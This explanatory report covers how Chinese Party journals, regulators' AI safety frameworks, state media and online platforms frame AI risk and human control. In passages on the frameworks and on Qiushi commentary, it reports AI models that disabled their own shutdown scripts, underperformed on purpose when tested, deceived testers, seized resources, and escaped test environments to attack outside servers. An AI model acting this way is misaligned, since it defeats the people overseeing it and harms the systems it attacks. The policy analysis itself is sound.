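# How Chinese-language media and online communities frame AI safety and human control

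## Who discusses AI risk in Chinese, and in what words

People who write in Chinese discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Communist Party journals, newspapers, technology news sites, company reports and scholarly papers, and on social platforms with hundreds of millions of users. Most of this writing comes from mainland China, where the Party supervises the press and the platforms take down what the authorities forbid. Writers in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere live under other laws. Some writers worry that people could lose control of AI systems altogether, while others write about fraud, jobs, privacy, cheating at school or political stability.

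Evidence of concern about AI in mainland China is mixed. In a 32-country Ipsos survey from spring 2026, 85% of respondents there agreed that AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 38% in the United States (Ipsos, 2026). That September, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing dismissed a week of American warnings as "fearmongering" and worried more that people would use AI to tear society apart. But in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原) (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), which warned that AI might come to threaten human survival.

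Part of the conflict arises because Ipsos asked about products and services, and a person can enjoy a translation app while fearing a machine that nobody can switch off. The rest depends on who was writing, who they were writing for, and what they were free to write.

### Where people write, and who they are

The Party's publications carry the most authority. *Qiushi* sets out doctrine for officials, and *People's Daily* is the Party's newspaper. Xinhua (新华社), the state news agency, publishes commentaries explaining leaders' statements. After Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) went through the speech point by point. Scholars write at greater length in *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a theory magazine that appears on *Qiushi*'s website.

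"*Qiushi* warned" can refer to the journal or to its website (求是网), which also runs lighter comment of its own. Qing Yuan's essay appeared in the journal, and eleven days later the website reissued the passage on human survival in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). A July piece by Zhong Yan (钟言) (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), appeared only under the website's name. It retold, with jokes, how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

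State newspapers and commercial news sites reach a broader public, and much of their coverage of AI catastrophe originates abroad. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of one example. On 8 September 2026, the American outlet Axios reported that three researchers at the AI company Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *Global Times*, a state tabloid, retold the story, and Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, carried the *Global Times* version two days after the Axios report.

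Coverage of China's own AI industry is more positive. The research group China Media Project contrasted Xinhua's celebratory reporting with a complaint from Zhu Songchun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu said the field was exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. He was objecting to hype, not warning that AI is dangerous. Private technology outlets such as Leiphone and Jiqizhixin have no licence to gather political news, but they can still cover product launches, research papers and company disputes.

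Many of these outlets also publish on WeChat, the messaging and payments app that nearly everyone in China uses. Its "public accounts" work like newsletters, letting people and organisations send subscribers articles, some as long as an academic paper. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site like Quora, many of whose users work in technology or study computer science. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) compared who writes on the two platforms. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts up to the end of 2020, removed duplicates, advertisements and plain news, and sorted the remaining 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts by author.

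| Author | WeChat articles | Zhihu posts |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 47.1% | 14% |
| Media | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| Technology industry | 18% | 16.1% |
| General public | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| Government-affiliated bodies and Party-state media | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Others | 4.3% | – |

The Zhihu column may overstate the general public's share, because Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted all anonymous and unverified authors as general public, including engineers who gave no job title. Still, the gap between the platforms is too wide for this to explain all of it, and their authors had different worries. Mao (2022), summarising the study under the same title, reported that WeChat authors focused on responsibility, privacy and bias, while Zhihu users wrote more about the future of humanity.

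Weibo carries short public posts and is where anger spreads fastest. In 2018 its users attacked a video in which the AI company Megvii demonstrated a system for watching pupils' faces and emotions in class. The Ministry of Education later issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite this sequence as a sign that officials respond to online criticism. Bilibili is a video site with a young audience. Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) mixes photographs with notes on shopping, study, work and daily life.

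The same people and texts turn up in several of these places. One widely shared WeChat article in the 2021 study responded to a Bilibili video in which a journalism student at Tsinghua University interviewed two young Megvii researchers about ethics. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist in Beijing, was among the most prolific WeChat authors in that study, and in January 2026 *People's Daily* published a dialogue between him and its commentator Peng Fei, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligent AI") (彭 and 曾, 2026). afraw's *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer at a large Chinese technology company who argues on LessWrong, the English-language forum where much of the debate about AI catastrophe takes place, but this single example doesn't show how many of his colleagues do the same.

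### What keeps a view out of print

Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post, so companies filter keywords, delete posts and close accounts, usually before any official complains. They do not publish lists of what they remove. Editors at news organisations take instructions from propaganda departments. Because writers know this, many soften a sentence, replace a sensitive word with a homophone or drop the subject altogether, in which case there is no trace of what they left out.

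The authorities also add material to online discussion. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite earlier research on paid commentators, whom Chinese internet users nickname the "50 cent party", and on public intellectuals who help steer opinion. They also cite a 2020 study which found that social media posts about AI in general mostly repeated the state media's story of economic benefit, with little critical debate. Their own search found a broad range of concerns. The two results are compatible, because a search for "AI ethics" finds people who write about ethics.

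A hypothetical example shows how far such filters can distort a count. Suppose 30 of every 100 users worry about some use of AI. If fear of trouble makes them half as likely to post as other users, or if moderators delete half of their posts, they account for about 18% of visible posts (15 of 85). If worry instead makes them twice as likely to post, the same 30 users account for about 46% (60 of 130). Outsiders don't know the rates of posting and deletion, so they can't infer from the posts how many users are worried.

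The limits on what can be published also vary by subject. Fear of runaway machines is plainly allowed. Zhong Yan, on a Party website, reported an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control completely. Criticism of the state's own use of AI is riskier. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample test questions for a Chinese AI safety standard. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write the questions, which test, among other things, whether a chatbot treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The questions are meant for chatbots, but they give a fair idea of which subjects are risky for people too. Silence about police use of facial recognition is therefore much weaker evidence of contentment than silence about superintelligence would be.

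### English terms and Chinese words

English-language specialists use a few terms with fairly settled meanings. *Safety* means preventing harm that AI systems might cause through accident or misuse, while *security* means protecting the systems from attack. *Alignment* is the work of making a system's aims and behavior match what people intend or value. *Loss of control* means that a system acts in ways no one can correct or stop, with no clear way to regain control. An *existential risk* is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

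Chinese has a single word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, translates 人工智能安全 as "AI safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open, and the translator behind the newsletter ChinAI uses the same slash. When Xinhua asks how to guarantee *anquan* (安全如何保障) once algorithms take part in decisions, the reader may think of a car crash, a hacked power grid or an unstable society. The word also covers state security, which is why a safety test could include a question about human rights.

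可控 (*kekong*) means controllable, and it usually appears with *anquan*, as when Xinhua calls on the world to 确保人工智能安全可控 ("ensure that AI is safe and controllable"). The phrase doesn't specify who does the controlling, which could be an engineer, a company, a regulator or humankind. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that early official documents focused more on security and sovereign control over AI than on the technical safety of the systems. It dates the first hint of concern about technical safety to 2021, when a government expert committee called for AI to always remain under human control.

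Adding 自主 to 可控 ("controllable") gives 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "self-reliant and controllable", which refers to control over supply chains. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?"), published in *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿) in 2026, the scholar Yang Jianlei writes of key components that are not yet 自主可控, meaning that China still depends on foreign suppliers for them. A chip can be 自主可控 and still run a model that nobody understands. On its own, 自主 can also mean "autonomous". Qing Yuan's essay uses it for AI agents that act by themselves, which is close to the opposite of what a safety researcher would call controllable.

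The ordinary word for things getting out of hand is 失控 (*shikong*), which Chinese speakers also use for cars, fires and tempers. Zhong Yan applies it to Hinton's scenario of total loss of control and, a few lines later, to the Hugging Face break-in (这次人工智能失控, "this time AI got out of control"), a serious incident that the company found and stopped. A count of articles containing 失控 would not distinguish the two. Qing Yuan describes existential risk more clearly, without a technical term, as risks 威胁人类生存, "threatening human survival". The same sentence contains 智能爆发, whose meaning is less certain. It looks like "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might improve itself at runaway speed, but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

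The Chinese term for alignment is 对齐 (*duiqi*), literally "to line things up". In the *People's Daily* dialogue, 彭 and 曾 (2026), Zeng says the real long-term challenge is 使超级人工智能与人类期望对齐, "to align superintelligent AI with human expectations". He doubts that the present method, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, will work on such a system. Staff at Chinese internet companies also say 对齐一下 ("let's align") when they want colleagues to reach a shared understanding before a meeting. Someone who knows the word only from the office may therefore take AI alignment to mean coordination and miss that researchers use it for an unsolved problem. A keyword search on Zhihu or Xiaohongshu will return both uses.

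以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*), "people-centred", was a slogan of Chinese development policy long before anyone applied it to AI. In Shanghai, Xi urged countries to hold to 以人为本、向上向善理念, "the idea of putting people first and striving for good". A speaker who uses 以人为本 commits to human welfare but leaves largely open who decides what that welfare requires.

人的主体地位 (*ren de zhuti diwei*), or "human primacy", is a stronger claim. In philosophy, 主体 means the "subject", the one who acts and judges, as opposed to the object acted upon. The editors of *Red Flag Manuscripts* urge readers to 坚守人的主体地位, "hold fast to human primacy". Yang explains why in Marxist terms, arguing that AI cannot take the place of humans because it is an instrument of production without consciousness, moral judgement or responsibility. Wang Meihua (王美华) (2026), in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, a page in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*,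 compares letting AI think for you to eating bread that somebody else has chewed. People could lose primacy in this sense through laziness, even if every machine did exactly as it was told.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Party and government texts show what the leadership wants officials to repeat, or at least allows in print. They are poor evidence of what any leader privately believes, and a warning in a journal does not show that funding or inspections will follow. Official bodies also differ in their views. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, a much milder assessment than the one in *Qiushi*.

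Press coverage shows which warnings reach readers and whom reporters quote, but not whether anyone was persuaded. Platform posts better show how people argue in their own words, including arguments that pollsters did not think to ask about, but the shares mean little for the reasons above. Mao and Shi-Kupfer give another reason: they relied on the search engines Sogou and Baidu, whose ranking methods they could not inspect.

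Surveys can give proportions, but only for the population they sample. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in mainland China through an online platform and warns that they were more urban, more educated or better off than the country as a whole. Its margin of error of 3.5 percentage points accounts for random sampling error, but not for the villagers and pensioners who were never on the platform, or for people who give the answer they think is safe. Even honest answers can be hard to interpret. Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* that Chinese enthusiasm for AI may be hard to tell apart from fear, because so many people remember how millions lost their jobs in the 1990s. A worker who rushes to learn AI tools because she is afraid of being left behind may well tell a pollster that the tools are useful. Experiments that change one thing and compare the answers can separate some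 of these motives, though only for the people and wording the experimenters chose.

Scientists and companies sign their names, so readers can check their statements against their papers, tests and product releases. They also have to please funders, customers and regulators. Scholarly essays lay out their arguments in full and are the best place to learn what a phrase like 人的主体地位 implies, but perhaps only a few thousand specialists read them. Writers in Taiwan or Singapore can say things that a mainland editor would cut. However, they grew up in different societies, so their opinions don't show what mainland writers think but keep to themselves.

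## What Party and government texts say about control

In September 2024, Chinese regulators put the danger of AI taking control from people last in a list of risks. Two years later, two months before Qing Yuan's warning in *Qiushi*, they wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development. Throughout this period, the regulators said their first priority was innovation in AI.

### Three versions of the safety framework

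The change is easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published each September since 2024. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories among the contributors to the 2025 version. That version therefore records what regulators, academics and companies could agree to publish.

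TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last, listed under ethics, is that AI could become uncontrollable "in the future". In the committee's English translation, AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The preceding item concerns changing views on employment, fertility and education, so an official skimming the list could easily have taken the whole group as speculation about a distant society.

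The official English translation states that "there is a risk" of all this. Reuters translated the passage more cautiously in a report carried by The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In its version, nobody could rule out that future AI might do these things, and the risk was of AI "competing with humans for control".

The September 2025 version added the risk of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, describes how AI might make "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" and then start gathering resources and power. A leap is harder to govern than steady progress because regulators who plan to tighten the rules as models improve may get no intermediate stage at which to do it.

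The latest version of the framework also adds a new principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"). An appendix calls for developers to make sure that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", meaning an off switch. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article, compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. In a commentary on the CAC's own website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that one aim of the framework was to protect humanity's long-term survival. The regulator thus published such language about a year before *Qiushi* did.

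In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models improve themselves recursively. A better model helps to build its successor, which can then do the same job faster. The framework leaves open whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control, but says the question needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

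It is unclear how much acceleration they had in mind. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Starts Building Itself"), an essay published that July on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), judged that the publicly known cases amounted only to partial self-improvement. It still argued that even this threatened the usual approach to risk, which is to raise the dam as the water rises.

A more important change comes later in version 3.0, which now lists 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour that departs from expectations") among the technical defects of models, alongside invented answers and malicious prompts. A model may take system privileges and outside resources without permission, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into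 real outside systems. The 2024 text linked the acquisition of resources to self-aware machines, whereas the 2026 text treats it as a fault that engineers have already seen and that doesn't require self-awareness. The shutdown cases also expose a weakness in the 2025 advice, since an off switch is of little use if the model can disable it.

Smaller edits point in the same direction. The 2024 version promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights. The corresponding sentence in version 3.0 adds threats to 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development"). Version 3.0 also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks, but in the same passage that makes AI innovation the 第一要务 ("first priority").

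Analysts disagree about whether such warnings are meant for Chinese companies or for foreigners. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the English edition of version 3.0 as a sign that it was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 had drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. It also launched version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event. Sheehan and Singer have the better evidence, because a programme of standards takes years of work, far more than a translation.

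### Agents, Xi's speech and a security minister's essay

In May 2026, between the second and third versions, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running code or making purchases with little supervision. According to Reuters, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own initiative.

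Giving the user the last word is a narrower idea than human control in general. It lets users stop an agent from emptying their bank accounts, but doesn't prevent them from telling it to steal from other people. A user who is asked for approval two hundred times a day will also soon click "yes" without reading. Version 3.0, four months later, has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

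Xi Jinping made four proposals in his July speech at the World AI Conference. According to Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay, the first was openness and innovation, the second was 强化风险意识，确保安全可控 ("strengthen awareness of risk, ensure that AI is safe and controllable"), the third was exchange between civilisations, and the fourth was better global governance. Reuters reported Xi demanded that AI "always remain under human control", and Thorbecke says Xi later repeated this point to Donald Trump.

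Officials quickly took up Xi's words. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of version 3.0 on Xinhua's website, gives his phrase about risk and controllability as the framework's guiding principle. The framework's opening sentence also repeats Xi word for word, without attribution. A longer passage, which lists laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response and ends with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"), is identical in the framework and the *Qiushi* essay. The repetition across the speech, the framework and the essay is good evidence that officials treat the formula as approved, but not that they each independently concluded that humans should control AI.

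Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned of a different danger on 13 September, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. He wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security across the board. His examples, according to Reuters, were Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. His essay expresses a fear of hostile users rather than of losing control of AI, since a model that obeyed its American operators perfectly would worry him at least as much as one that escaped them.

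### One sentence in *Qiushi*

Qing Yuan's essay became famous abroad for a single sentence. In it, Qing Yuan writes that frontier (most advanced) models 已有脱离人类约束的迹象 ("already show signs of breaking free of human restraint"), and that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks to human survival may even appear. Qing Yuan states only the first claim as fact, hedging the second with 有可能 ("may") and the third with the weaker 甚至可能 ("may even").

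The usual Chinese for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a discussion note on the path to superintelligence, prints the English phrase beside it, and 虎嗅网 uses it for the mathematician I. J. Good's original 1965 idea. 爆炸 describes bombs and gas mains exploding, while 爆发 describes volcanic eruptions, epidemics and sudden bursts of talent. Qing Yuan's use of 爆发 could therefore mean runaway self-improvement or only a burst of progress.

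The context suggests that 爆发 means runaway self-improvement. One paragraph earlier, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show features of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化). It is also hard to see why a mere boom in products would give machines new goals. If 爆发 instead refers to the progress now under way, the sentence is still not reassuring, because it implies that dangerous goals could develop without any special runaway stage. Qing Yuan may have used the odd word only because the author is not a specialist.

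The sentence takes up 75 of the essay's roughly 4,000 characters. It ends a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan introduces it with 更令人警惕的是 ("more alarming still"), which ranks it above those dangers, and then immediately concludes that no country can cope with such risks alone. Much of the rest of the essay is about inequality between countries, slow negotiations and American-style export controls, though it refers only to "individual countries" (个别国家). It reports, crediting the World Bank, that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models.

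Qing Yuan wants governance to speed up and does not propose slowing AI development, an idea Chinese state media had attacked when Anthropic proposed it. Qing Yuan says countries should develop and share tools for spotting risks, tracing software flaws and detecting fakes, so that regulators can keep up with the technology. They should also set red lines, build systems for monitoring and emergency response, and leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Richer countries should give developing ones computing power and training.

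The essay's advice on diplomacy fits badly with its warning. Since rival blocs will not reach a full agreement soon, Qing Yuan proposes building trust through less sensitive subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This familiar diplomatic method may be the only one available, but if frontier models are already breaking free of restraint, it leaves the most alarming problem until last. Qing Yuan doesn't say where the red lines should be, or what a company should do if it finds that its model has crossed one.

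The website's editors split the online excerpts of 27 November into two articles, one on the dangers and one on the remedies, posted less than a minute apart. Someone who saw only the article on the dangers would have thought the essay much bleaker than it is in the journal.

### How much authority the essay carries

In a comment that jacquesthibs shared on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Judging that claim requires knowing how analysts rank Chinese official texts. They look at who issued a text and whether anyone has to obey it, and a text can rank high on one measure but low on the other.

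In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng arranged policy in layers from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. She ranked documents from Central Committee plenums, which the Party holds once or twice a year to set the country's direction, among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. The plenum of July 2024 resolved to create oversight systems for AI safety, and the official study guide, which Xi co-edited, called for forward-looking prevention. Few texts rank higher than the plenum's resolution, but it gave AI companies nothing specific to do. The CAC's rules on chatbots rank lower politically, but a company must register its service and assess its safety to comply with them.

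*Qiushi* has political standing but no legal force. The byline 青原 (Qing Yuan) comes without a post or an institution, and an essay under Xi's name would carry far more weight. The warning about human survival can therefore be read as the view of one author whom the journal's editors chose to print. One piece of evidence for this reading is that Qing Yuan quotes Xi at length elsewhere in the essay but does not attribute the warning to him.

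Sheehan's claim still holds, because he was comparing outlets and did not say that the leadership had adopted the view. The outlet was new, but the idea had already appeared elsewhere. TC260 had included threats to human survival in version 3.0 two months earlier, and Wang had written about humanity's survival on the CAC's website in 2025. These texts make it unlikely that the sentence was one author's unusual view that an editor missed. They show that a regulator, its advisers and the Party's leading theorists all regard extinction as a suitable subject for officials. The same language in a plenum decision or a speech by Xi would be evidence that the view had become the leadership's settled position.

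### Control of machines, of content and of supply chains

Official writers also use "control" for three different relationships, sometimes within one document.

Xi's formula and the off switches concern people's control over machines, but even here the vocabulary is loose. Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes a thing's failure to work as its rules or users require from people's loss of the ability to operate and manage it. A warehouse robot that leaves its route is out of control only in the first sense if a worker can still pull the plug, while a model that disables its own shutdown script is out of control in both. Version 2.0 of the framework also applies the phrase to "loss of control over knowledge" of nuclear, biological and chemical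 weapons, where the fear is that terrorists will learn too much from AI that does what they ask.

The state's control over content has had far more effect on the law. Sheehan and Singer call it the main driver of China's binding AI rules to date, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Version 1.0 warns that AI-generated material could threaten "ideological security", and version 3.0 warns that attackers could trick a model past its 安全护栏 ("safety guardrails") into producing illegal information. These guardrails may block an essay on human rights as well as a recipe for nerve gas. A company can therefore strengthen them and truthfully report progress on *anquan* without learning anything about whether its model would deceive a tester.

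The frameworks discuss China's control over its own technology under supply chains. Version 1.0 accuses certain countries of disrupting supplies of chips, software and tools through export restrictions. Version 3.0 repeats the accusation and adds services. Chen's essay raises a similar concern, since it is also about foreign technology that China doesn't control.

These aims can conflict, because a policy that gives China more control over its technology may leave people with less control over AI systems. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce dependence on American suppliers. But version 3.0 acknowledges that users can also remove or weaken these models' safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

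Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Even a leadership that cared only about staying in power would therefore have reason to fear such AI, so critics who see only self-interest in Beijing's warnings have not shown that the warnings are insincere.

### From wording to enforcement

These texts don't show which officials fear superintelligence and which only copy out the approved phrase, but they contain some evidence about enforcement. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, acknowledged to state television that version 3.0 of the framework is guidance and not mandatory law, but called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. He also expected customers to trust firms that follow it. Both incentives carry some weight because regulators in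 China can make life difficult for a company without going to court.

Sheehan and Singer expect guidance to turn into rules much faster in China than in the United States. They cite the labelling of AI-generated content, on which standards took effect within about a year of version 1.0. Work on risks from AI systems themselves has gone less smoothly. Ng described a TC260 technical document of February 2024 that advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification. It had no concrete tests for them, and when the committee began turning the document into a national standard, the first draft that May did not specify those risks. Ng thought regulators could still use their existing tools. For instance, they could tell a company that must already assess its chatbot before registering it to check whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

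Officials say that the testing is incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report from the week of version 3.0's release, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that there was still an urgent need to fill gaps in routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Neither mentioned tests of whether a model would let people switch it off.

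## How newspapers and technology media report warnings about AI

Chinese media responded very differently to two essays on the dangers of AI that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published in 2026. The first, "The Adolescence of Technology", came out on 26 January and ran to 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Chinese technology outlets summarised it respectfully. The second, published on 12 September, called for slower AI development. *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" the next day.

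The first essay was also hostile to China's government. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quoted Amodei saying that the government was autocratic and ran a high-tech surveillance state, and adding that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Many Chinese readers never saw such lines because editors had cut them.

### Four Western essays in Chinese

The fullest evidence on the earlier coverage comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It draws on 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

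| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The US should secure its lead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not published |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not published |
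| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | The US and China race towards superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | Powerful AI brings several grave risks that people can defend against | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

Most of the sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six drew more. On Zhihu, threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views and those on "AI 2027" nearly 200,000. A million readers would be fewer than one in a thousand people in China, and some of the views must be repeat visits. But the most careful summaries came from AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), WeChat accounts about AI with millions of followers each, so the readers probably included many people who build AI systems.

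State media showed little interest. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site, covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy", but the study found no other state-affiliated coverage. Some of the interest from private media had little to do with safety, since a second wave of articles on "Situational Awareness" came a year later, after Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made large returns.

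The study classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on what the essay said. Within a day of the January essay, AI Era wrote that humanity was about to gain unimaginable powers, which hung over people like a sword of Damocles, and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". Some American coverage was cooler. Quartz wrote that the same essay also read as a "positioning statement" by a company with a lot of money at stake.

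### What editors cut

Only 43% of the 61 sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, mostly in passing. Some editors replaced words that referred to China, and others removed whole passages. A headhunting firm's translation of an essay changed "CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) to "large state entities". The technology account 硅星GenAI wrote about people misusing AI to seize power, but left out that Amodei had the Chinese government in mind. AI Era's shortened timeline of "AI 2027" omitted China, although the original story is about a race with China.

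Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial news provider, published an almost complete translation of Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". It dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat but kept the general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. Readers could still learn that AI might entrench a dictatorship, but the translation didn't identify the Party as the one that most worried Amodei.

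The cuts seem to have protected the Party's reputation more than they hid American hostility. Longport, a Chinese finance app, told its readers that Amodei wanted strict controls on chip exports. Chinese newspapers often complain about such controls, so an editor takes little risk by mentioning them. Printing the claim that the Party might build a totalitarian nightmare is riskier.

AI Frontiers concluded that individual writers and editors had probably made the cuts without orders from the state. The original essays, which a serious effort to suppress the ideas would have targeted first, were freely accessible in mainland China, and some outlets discussed the China passages openly. The cuts also ranged from a single changed term to an entire storyline, whereas an instruction from the propaganda authorities would probably have produced more uniform results.

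This evidence makes a general order unlikely, but it can't rule out a phone call to one editor. Editors who censor themselves are also responding to the state. Readers' tastes may explain some of the omissions. AI Frontiers suggests that these outlets' readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. That would also help explain why only six articles covered "Superintelligence Strategy", which is mostly about deterrence between states.

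### How much 61 articles can show

The percentages for single essays are based on very few articles. AI Frontiers doesn't publish the counts, but roughly 12 of 20 articles on "AI 2027" and 4 of 22 on Amodei's essay would produce its figures of 60% and 18%. If these were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 39% to 78% for "AI 2027" and about 7% to 39% for Amodei's essay. The interval for the 42-point gap between them would be about 12 to 63 points.

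If each article were a separate decision, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred times. But Chinese sites often republish or adapt each other's summaries, so one editor's cut can appear in several places, and the real uncertainty is greater. The gap also doesn't show that editors censored Amodei's essay more heavily, because the race between the two countries is the plot of "AI 2027", whereas a summary of Amodei's essay can cover bioweapons and unemployment without mentioning China.

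The 85% figure is firmer, with a range of about 74% to 92%, but "neutral" means only that the writer did not take sides, whatever the effect on readers. By this definition, the Wall Street News translation could count as neutral despite the missing paragraph. AI Frontiers describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". Its examples support this description better than its percentage does, because writers who withhold judgement may be sympathetic or may only have wanted to publish before their rivals.

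### The reaction in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up work on its successors, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thought a more capable group with similar faults might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

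Amodei also asked Washington to keep China behind in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quoted his request that it "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against chip smuggling and distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese newspapers focused on these passages.

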